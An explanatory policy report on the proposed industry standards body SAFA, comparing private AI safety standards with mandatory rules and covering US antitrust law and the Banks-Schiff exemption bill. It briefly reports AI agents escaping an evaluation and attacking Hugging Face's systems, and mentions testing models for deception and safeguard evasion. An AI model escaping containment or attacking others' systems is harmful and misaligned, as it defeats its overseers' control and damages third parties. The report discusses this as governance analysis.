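# Can safety standards written by frontier AI developers replace mandatory rules?

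## What is being proposed, and what would it have to replace?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. Frontier developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, train models at or near that level. These models write software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and find weaknesses in other people's systems. Many developers and governments fear that later models will help people make biological weapons, or will act outside their operators' control. The companies already test for these dangers and publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities each developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

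*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to found their own standards body, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would write common safety requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models. Some governments are meanwhile preparing laws on the same subject. Whether SAFA's standards could make such laws unnecessary depends partly on what SAFA becomes, and partly on what a law does that a standard ordinarily does not.

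### Standards, rules and the ground between them

A technical standard is a written description of how to make, test or measure something, precise enough that different people who follow it get the same result. Bolt threads and mattress flame tests both follow standards. A safety standard for AI models might specify which dangerous abilities developers must test for, how hard testers must try to defeat the safeguards, and which results rule out a release.

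The word "standard" doesn't specify who wrote the text or who has to follow it. Open committees of manufacturers, customers, academics and officials write many standards, and outsiders can comment on the drafts. A consortium standard comes from a closed or small group of companies and binds only those that accept it. Based on reports so far, SAFA's standards would be consortium standards.

A mandatory rule is a requirement that the law imposes on every company it covers, with a public authority able to punish a breach. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a plan for such rules that the Australian government announced on 10 November. Frontier companies operating in the country would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly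 and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". There is not yet any draft legislation, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies the rules would cover.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere on a scale from voluntary to mandatory, with promises at the voluntary end. In November 2026, several governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" in which the companies promised to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had made clear how the commitments would be enforced. Leading developers also made promises in an accord they gave the White House in September, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier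 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described as a voluntary document that charts a path towards self-regulation. Even a promise can carry some legal weight in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission may treat a company's misleading public statement as a deceptive practice.

A contract is more binding. A company that joins a standards body can sign an agreement to follow the standards, admit auditors, and pay a fine or lose its membership if it doesn't comply. Courts enforce such agreements, but only between the parties, so they don't bind companies that never signed and usually stop binding a company once it resigns.

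Supervised self-regulation is closer to the mandatory end of the range. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, with or without a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. A statute is at the mandatory end and applies to companies whether they agree or not.

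A requirement can become more or less binding while its wording stays the same. A legislature can write a private standard into law, and a government can make a planned requirement voluntary. In Washington, the shift has mostly been towards voluntary measures. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described a pattern in which proposals for binding review of AI models became voluntary after contact with industry.

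### How the plan arose

The idea of a joint body came out of a few disorderly months in American policy. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order giving the federal government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. The review would be voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an agency report in Gulf News, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks still worried that officials might one day make the review compulsory, and Trump dropped the order at the last minute.

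The following month the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, which hoped to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. So within a few weeks, the developers had seen a voluntary scheme collapse and an improvised mandatory one replace it.

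On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The paper suggests that the United States could set up a standards body much like FINRA, as a federally overseen partnership or self-regulatory organisation funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests of what a model can do. Any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer had released it for others to download and modify. Models below the thresholds, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

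Developers would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it to be sold in the American market. Hassabis would have developers help with the early tests, but the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass. It might even coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough.

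The published text promises a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, where he described a board with an independent majority and said he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. It also points out that Hassabis wanted every frontier model covered regardless of origin, but did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit theirs.

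The White House took up a version of the plan, but progress had stalled by late August. The Information, in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, reported that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering developers of state-of-the-art models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also reported the stall. This draft was separate from the order that Trump abandoned in May. By 4 September, according to Constantin's summary of Politico's reporting, the two remaining options were a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood studios run for films.

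Accounts differ on why the draft stalled. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Chinese financial journalist 李, who also draws on The Information, gives more weight to opposition from Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible, since Zuckerberg had raised his concerns with Trump by telephone in mid-August. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

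On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea it traced to Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA in late 2026 or early 2027.

By 4 December 2026, none of the three companies had publicly confirmed a launch. That day, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles III presented a separate set of industry-backed principles with no regulatory force. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported from the event that Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, had called for international standards. The article did not mention SAFA. SAFA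 is still a plan known mostly through unnamed sources, and any of its features could change.

### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write norms for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and run a certification scheme for independent auditors.

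SAFA may test models itself, but this is still under discussion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing. Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources to test increasingly complex models and want SAFA to run its own tests as well, but they have not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

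Membership is also an open question. As in Hassabis's proposal, SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, but the working group expects Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. It is hard to see how that would happen if they had not joined, because a private body cannot oblige a competitor to hand over a model, even if it declares the model frontier-class.

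There is even less information about enforcement. Stan reported that the companies had based the plan on FINRA and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The comparison needs care because FINRA, which regulates brokers, works under a federal supervisor and SAFA would not. The plan lost its connection to the state between July and September, and it seems to have lost several other features along with it.

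| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, on the reports of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of government | Federal oversight | None |
| Testing before release | By the body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Support for third-party tests; SAFA's own tests under discussion |
| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes, after a voluntary phase | None reported |
| Models covered | All above the benchmarks, from any country, open or closed | Benchmarks to come; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
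| Coordinated slowdown | Possible | None reported |

SAFA's choice of leaders and advisers might indicate how independent it would be, but those choices are also unsettled. 李 listed candidates for the leadership posts from both political parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet formally approached some of these people.

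### Who wants what

The three developers support a common body for overlapping reasons. Hassabis argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it, and that a technical body could revise its tests every few months as models improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Hassabis presented the standards body as part of the answer. Hassabis also told Axios that companies want a predictable procedure after the summer's improvised crackdown.

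At least on paper, the founders of SAFA see it as a supplement to public rules or a step towards them, and they have not claimed that private standards make public rules unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has asked the US government for formal safety standards and a regulator. Reuters had reported on 9 September that the company wanted national rules to be mandatory. Amodei has argued for a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis, in his own text, foresees a compulsory stage.

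Meta rejects industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg says that no private or public body should govern AI safety and that each company should answer for its own products. However, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collected reports that he drafted the voluntary White House accord. Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers use to train their models, has a more basic objection. Huang called the warnings of catastrophe irresponsible and "not grounded on science," according to The Straits Times, and anyone who agrees will see little for a safety body to do.

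Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the companies writing the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said that AI does need guardrails, but he objected to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. (Antitrust law determines whether competitors may agree on such standards.) Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who have no say in it.

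Some critics worry that the standards will be too weak. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. One person with experience of the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public alarm by creating a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. Other critics expect the standards to be too heavy, and a standard can be both burdensome and weak. For example, requiring an expensive audit of paperwork would cost the three founders little but shut out a small rival, without making a dangerous model any safer.

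The best argument for a private or semi-private body is distrust of government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the legal scholar Gadinis (2026) argued that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, and that a regulator under White House control would be the wrong way to provide it. TechCentral reported a related fear that Hassabis's original plan would leave Washington in control and only make that control easier to exercise. People who hold this view want a body that is independent of both politicians and developers. One that three developers founded and paid for would more easily be independent of politicians than of developers.

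Congress has made little progress on mandatory rules. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed federal safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, with independent audits to confirm that a developer meets them before release. Senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

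### Six requirements for a substitute

The United States has no relevant federal law, and laws can also be lax, out of date or badly enforced, so it would be unfair to compare SAFA's eventual standard with a perfect law. A private standard that does some good while legislators argue is worth having, even if it does much less than a mandatory rule would.

Saying that a standard can replace a rule is a stronger claim, because it means the public can do without the rule once the standard exists. The standard would have to do what makes a good rule worth passing, which means meeting six requirements.

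1. The level is adequate to the risk. A standard can be clear, popular and universally followed and still permit the harm. This is a particular danger when its authors start by writing down what they already do.

2. The standard covers every developer able to cause the harm. If four companies can build a model that helps an attacker disable a power grid, a standard that binds three of them leaves the grid exposed, and it may also hand the fourth a commercial advantage for staying out.

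3. Someone the developer does not control checks compliance. An outside auditor is not automatically independent: it matters who chooses the auditor, who pays, who decides what the auditor may see, and whether an unwelcome finding costs the auditor its next contract.

4. A breach costs more than compliance. The size of the penalty is only half of this, since a company may also reckon on not being caught. If a breach is worth *G* to the company, the penalty is *P* and the chance of detection is *q*, then breaking the standard pays whenever *G* is greater than *qP*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that skipping a month of safety work is worth $500 million and that the chance of detection is one in five. The penalty then has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter. Lost customers and damaged reputation count towards *P*, so a private body with no power to fine is not necessarily helpless, but expulsion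 from a club is unlikely to come to that much.

5. The companies bound by the standard cannot loosen it alone. The temptation to do so will be strongest when a requirement is about to delay a valuable product, which is also when the requirement matters most. Some outside party has to be able to refuse the change. With a statute that party is the legislature, or an agency acting under it.

6. The public learns what it needs. Hospitals, banks and governments have to prepare for what new models can do, and voters have to judge whether the arrangement works. Incident reports that circulate only among developers would help the developers and nobody else.

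These requirements depend on one another. Independent checking does little if a bad result has no consequences, and a heavy penalty has little effect if companies can amend the standard the week before the penalty would apply. Doing very well on one requirement therefore cannot make up for the absence of another, although a modest shortfall on any of them need not make a standard inadequate.

Among SAFA's reported functions, certified auditors could meet the third of the six requirements, depending on who appoints and pays them, and the incident norms could meet the sixth if the reports reach people outside the industry. The doubts about membership make it unclear whether SAFA would meet the second. Nothing has been reported about enforcement, which bears on the fourth, or about how SAFA would amend its standards. No one can judge the level of the standards until the text is available.

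### The comparison with consumer product law

American law already applies a test of this kind to ordinary goods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can write mandatory safety rules for household products. But under 15 U.S.C. 2056(b), it must rely on a voluntary standard instead if compliance with that standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and substantial compliance is likely.

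The first condition is almost identical to the first of the six requirements. The second covers coverage and, indirectly, the consequences of a breach, since manufacturers are unlikely to comply in large numbers if they gain by ignoring the standard. Other provisions of the law partly meet the remaining requirements. The Commission must set up procedures to monitor compliance with any standard it relies on. Under 15 U.S.C. 2064(b), a manufacturer that learns its product fails such a standard must tell the Commission, though the Act restricts what the Commission may then publish about a named company. If an industry weakens its standard, the first condition may no longer hold, which would free the Commission to write a rule.

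The standard is voluntary, but a public agency decides whether it is good enough and can step in if it is not. A public backstop is a power like this, which takes effect when a private standard is too weak or companies ignore it. Congress has not given any agency the equivalent task for frontier AI. If SAFA opened tomorrow, the companies that wrote its standards would be the first to judge whether they were good enough.

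The consumer test is also more lenient than the six requirements in one respect, since "substantial" compliance allows for some manufacturers that don't comply. That is reasonable for toasters, because the injuries those manufacturers cause are roughly in proportion to their sales. But a single frontier model outside the standard might do most of the damage the standard was meant to prevent, which is why the second requirement includes every developer able to cause the harm.

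Another provision of the consumer statute, 15 U.S.C. 2058(f), is relevant to the critics' fears. Once manufacturers have adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the Commission may not issue a rule on the same risk unless it finds that the standard will not adequately reduce the risk or that substantial compliance is unlikely. The regulator therefore bears the burden of proof, and an industry that has its standard in place early has a legal defence against a stricter one. AI developers currently have no such protection. But if Congress followed the consumer model, a SAFA standard already in operation could make a mandatory rule harder to obtain, even if SAFA's founders had sincerely asked for both.

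## Can competitors lawfully agree on safety standards, and what would a safe harbour change?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell rival products to the same customers, so a safety standard they write together is also an agreement between competitors. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a crime, but the Justice Department normally prosecutes only cartels that fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets, so a safety body is more likely to face a civil suit. Federal and state authorities can sue, and so can customers and rivals who lose money. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses plus legal fees.

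### How courts judge an agreement

Every contract restrains trade a little, since a buyer who commits an order to one supplier can't give it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, and courts use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se (in themselves). Once the plaintiff proves that the competitors made such an agreement, the court won't consider evidence that it did no harm or had a good purpose. *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) confirmed this rule for price fixing. Courts also apply it when competitors divide markets, rig bids or impose a "naked" restriction on output, meaning that they agree to produce less when no joint project requires it.

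Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, which is why the law firm Holland & Knight calls the choice between the two methods decisive in its analysis of the developers' plans.

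Courts normally weigh product standards under the rule of reason, because a standard can help buyers. A hospital, for example, cannot find out for itself how easily an attacker could turn a model against its network. If every developer reports the result of the same test, the hospital can compare models, and developers have a reason to compete on security.

### Why "competition would be unsafe" is no defence

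The case that matters most for AI developers involved the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding would push engineers to lower their fees and then skimp on their work, leading to unsafe buildings and bridges.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether it was right to predict that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already judged that competition produces better goods as well as lower prices. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that its agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition is bad for its particular product. The Court added that exceptions for potentially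 dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The Court has kept to this rule. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Court found their boycott illegal per se, although better pay might well have meant better representation. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it cited both this case and the earlier one when it rejected the argument that wider social goals could excuse restraints in American college sports.

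Hassabis warns that commercial competition is pushing AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it, which is very close to the engineers' argument. The warning may be true, but a court couldn't accept it as a reason for private companies to restrain one another. Developers would have to defend a standard by arguing that it improves the product for buyers.

Describing safety as a benefit to competition works well for some risks and badly for others. A bank will pay for a model that attackers can't hijack. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer, and preventing their deaths is hard to defend on those grounds. Developers could reply that a disaster at one company would frighten customers away from all of them. That is a legitimate argument about the market, but it covers only a small part of the harm. Antitrust law therefore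 gives private standards the least credit for addressing the worst dangers.

### Four agreements, in order of legal risk

Developers run the least legal risk when they share information about threats such as distillation, which means training a cheap model on the answers of a better one. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how to recognise the accounts, both can block them without either promising to sell less or charge more. Sharing becomes a problem if, for example, a report on how someone defeated a safeguard also reveals what an unreleased model can do or when it will go on sale, because a competitor could plan its own launch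 around that.

A common test method carries somewhat more risk. Suppose the three companies agree on how to measure a model's ability to break into computers. Each can still release a model whatever its score, so the agreement doesn't directly reduce output. But the companies could choose tasks on which their own models look safe, or assume safeguards that only a company running its model on its own servers can provide. A promise to use this test and nothing stricter would be more suspect, because it would stop the companies from competing to be safer.

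A shared condition for release restricts what companies sell. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. Holland & Knight give an example of how this could work. Once a model can exploit software weaknesses without help at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. A court would probably weigh such a condition under the rule of reason if the threshold were objective, the evidence public and each company free to leave the agreement.

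Whether the agreement is lawful would depend largely on what happens to a company that fails or refuses the test. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the gas industry's association had denied its burner a seal of approval, using tests that weren't objective and that the manufacturer's competitors influenced. Gas utilities belonging to the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would break section 1. AI developers need enormous computing power, which Google rents out. If SAFA's members agreed not to host any model without SAFA's certificate, an excluded developer could bring much the same case.

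To replace a law, a private standard needs wide coverage and a serious penalty for breach. But the standard looks more like a boycott the harder a group of competitors presses outsiders to comply and the more it punishes those who don't.

The riskiest agreement is a joint limit on training or on release dates. The essay suggested that developers could coordinate on how much computing power they use in training, how they structure their training runs, and how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see such a limit as a restriction on output, which would be illegal per se if the court found no wider joint project behind it. They consider companies that invest jointly in safety research, while each sets its own timetable, to be in a much better position than companies that promise to slow down together.

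A 1969 case gives reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. The Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and had coordinated when to install them. The companies settled without admitting the allegations. Competitors who agree on the pace of a technology can also delay its safety features.

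Any developer may slow down alone. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators continuous access to a company's systems, also needs no agreement with a competitor, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for the others. Antitrust law also allows competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court set out in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The later *Allied Tube* decision limits this protection when companies lobby a private standards body. The three developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause and then obey it, whereas the same pause by private agreement might be illegal.

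### The protection that already exists

An antitrust safe harbour is a law or enforcement agency policy that removes or reduces the penalties for a defined kind of cooperation. An antitrust exemption goes further and takes the conduct outside antitrust law. Developers can already use some safe harbours, and these protect the less risky agreements best.

The main existing antitrust protection is the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research, added joint production in 1993, and extended it to organisations that write standards in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying organisation's standards work under the rule of reason, so they can't find it illegal per se. If the organisation also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

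To qualify for protection, the organisation must write voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Agreements to set prices or divide markets are not protected. The definition of a standards organisation also excludes its participants, so if Google helped to write an unlawful standard from which it stood to benefit, the organisation might owe single damages while Google still owed triple damages.

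SAFA, as the September reports described it, probably wouldn't qualify. Three developers can't represent a balance of interests when their customers, smaller competitors and open-model developers have no say. The founders could give those groups votes and a right of appeal, but they would then lose control over the text of the standards. Even with those changes, the founders could still face antitrust liability.

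The same Act also protects joint research ventures. These don't need open membership, and the protection covers the participating companies themselves. A shared laboratory that developed tests for dangerous capabilities might well qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market their products, and most agreements that restrict their other research. It would therefore give little protection to a joint condition for releasing models and none to a joint limit on training.

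Companies can also ask the government in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Justice Department replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. The two agencies issued a general statement on sharing such information in 2014. According to legal analysis republished on Mondaq, the statement covers technical matters such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. It doesn't address the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases.

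An agency's assurance applies only to that agency and describes only what it currently intends. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a judge may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the agencies thought the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance on modern markets. The guidelines dated from 2000 and included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including new forms of information and data sharing. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reported in July that the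 comment period had closed in May and that no replacement had followed. Antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance in mid-November, which suggests that there was none by then.

This gap affects even cooperation that is probably legal. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more on security. The lawyers' caution is understandable, because everyone benefits if a shared warning prevents an attack, but their own employer has to pay triple damages if it loses a lawsuit.

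### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Three days later, Lehane said that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety. NDTV Profit reported that he compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines.

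The two statements conflict less than they appear to if Lehane meant a standards body and shared tests, because Amodei was writing about a coordinated slowdown, which is a much harder case. But the request seems to have grown. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue such a slowdown.

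The officials who enforce antitrust law were mostly sceptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one. Combining an exemption with regulation sounded to him like "moat digging", meaning large companies were asking for a barrier against challengers. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and invited any developer with a concrete concern to a meeting. He also pointed to the 2014 statement as a possible model.

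Their predecessors from the Biden administration largely agreed, as Mondaq's survey of the debate shows. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on security, so no exemption is needed.

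Kanter is probably right about threat information and common tests. His assurance is less useful to a company lawyer, who has to consider what a future enforcer or private plaintiff might do. His claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating also assumes that each can take its time, and Amodei's complaint is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Courts cannot weigh that complaint under *Professional Engineers*, but Congress can.

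Congress didn't seem keen to grant an antitrust exemption. On 15 September two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, rejected one outright, in remarks that Mark (2026) reposted from Politico in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. Hawley said he would never agree to let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

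Specialists were calmer but reached a similar view. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance, preferably through prompt review letters. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules that out and the agencies have no expertise in it. A third wanted neither guidance nor an exemption and argued that regulation in advance is the best policy, because the major developers have already shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public.

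### What the Banks-Schiff bill would permit

Lawmakers had drafted an exemption before Amodei's essay appeared. On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the U.S. House version. The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation, and Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it.

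The bill covers more than distillation. Its list of security risks includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes those outcomes substantially more likely. For these risks, it would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

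Limiting tests can improve safety because tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from an evaluation, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same words would still cover an agreement to test less if the companies could prove that its purpose was to reduce risk.

| Agreement | Likely treatment now | Existing protection | Under the Banks-Schiff bill |
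|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | 2014 statement, review letters | Exempt |
| Common test method | Rule of reason, modest risk | Research Act, review letters | Joint work on tests exempt; a promise to use only one test is less clear |
| Common condition for release | Rule of reason, but per se if it supports some kinds of boycott | Review letters | Exempt after written notice |
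| Joint limit on training or release dates | Probably illegal per se | Almost none | Exempt after written notice |

A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that security was its exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of its conduct serving any other end. That standard is hard to meet when the restriction hurts the company's competitors. A company that receives shared information must also have controls to prevent that information from being used for other purposes.

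In other places, the bill is broader than its promoters suggest. The summary from Schiff's office says that market allocation and boycotts stay illegal, but the relevant clause applies only to the exchange of information and assistance. It doesn't cover agreements to delay or limit AI, where a boycott is a more obvious danger. The bill also doesn't say that companies may limit only their own models. On a literal reading, cloud companies could agree not to run a competitor's model and claim the exemption, if they could prove their purpose.

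The companies would not need the Justice Department's approval or have to wait for its response. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement, but would have to show either that the companies had failed to prove their purpose or that the agreement would probably increase the security risks overall. If the companies had proved their purpose, the court could not stop the agreement just because it harmed competition. The notices would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, so a developer harmed by an agreement might never learn its terms.

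It is unclear whether the bill will become law. The sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that act earlier in the year, and NDTV Profit's source said that the bill had been incorporated into the defence legislation. But the Congressional Record shows only that the U.S. Senate's *SA 6561*, the Banks-Schiff amendment to the Senate's defence bill, was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later but had not adopted it.

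A motion to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the final act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The exemption was therefore not yet law, and its inclusion in the final text was unconfirmed. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again under new Democratic majorities.

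### What an exemption would leave undone

An exemption like this one would let the developers cooperate but would not require anything of them. They could adopt a strict standard, a weak one or none, and companies outside the group would have no obligations. The main gain would be in enforcement. Courts refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so an exemption could let the companies hold each other to a promise that is now too risky to sign. That would help meet one of the six requirements for a substitute, that a breach has consequences. But the signatories could still release one another from the promise whenever they all found it inconvenient.

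The exemption could also weaken one of the few outside controls on a private standard. Critics fear that safety standards entrench large companies. This can happen even when the people who write them are sincere, because compliance has a fixed cost. If certification cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would consume 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $40 billion and 10% at one that earns $200 million.

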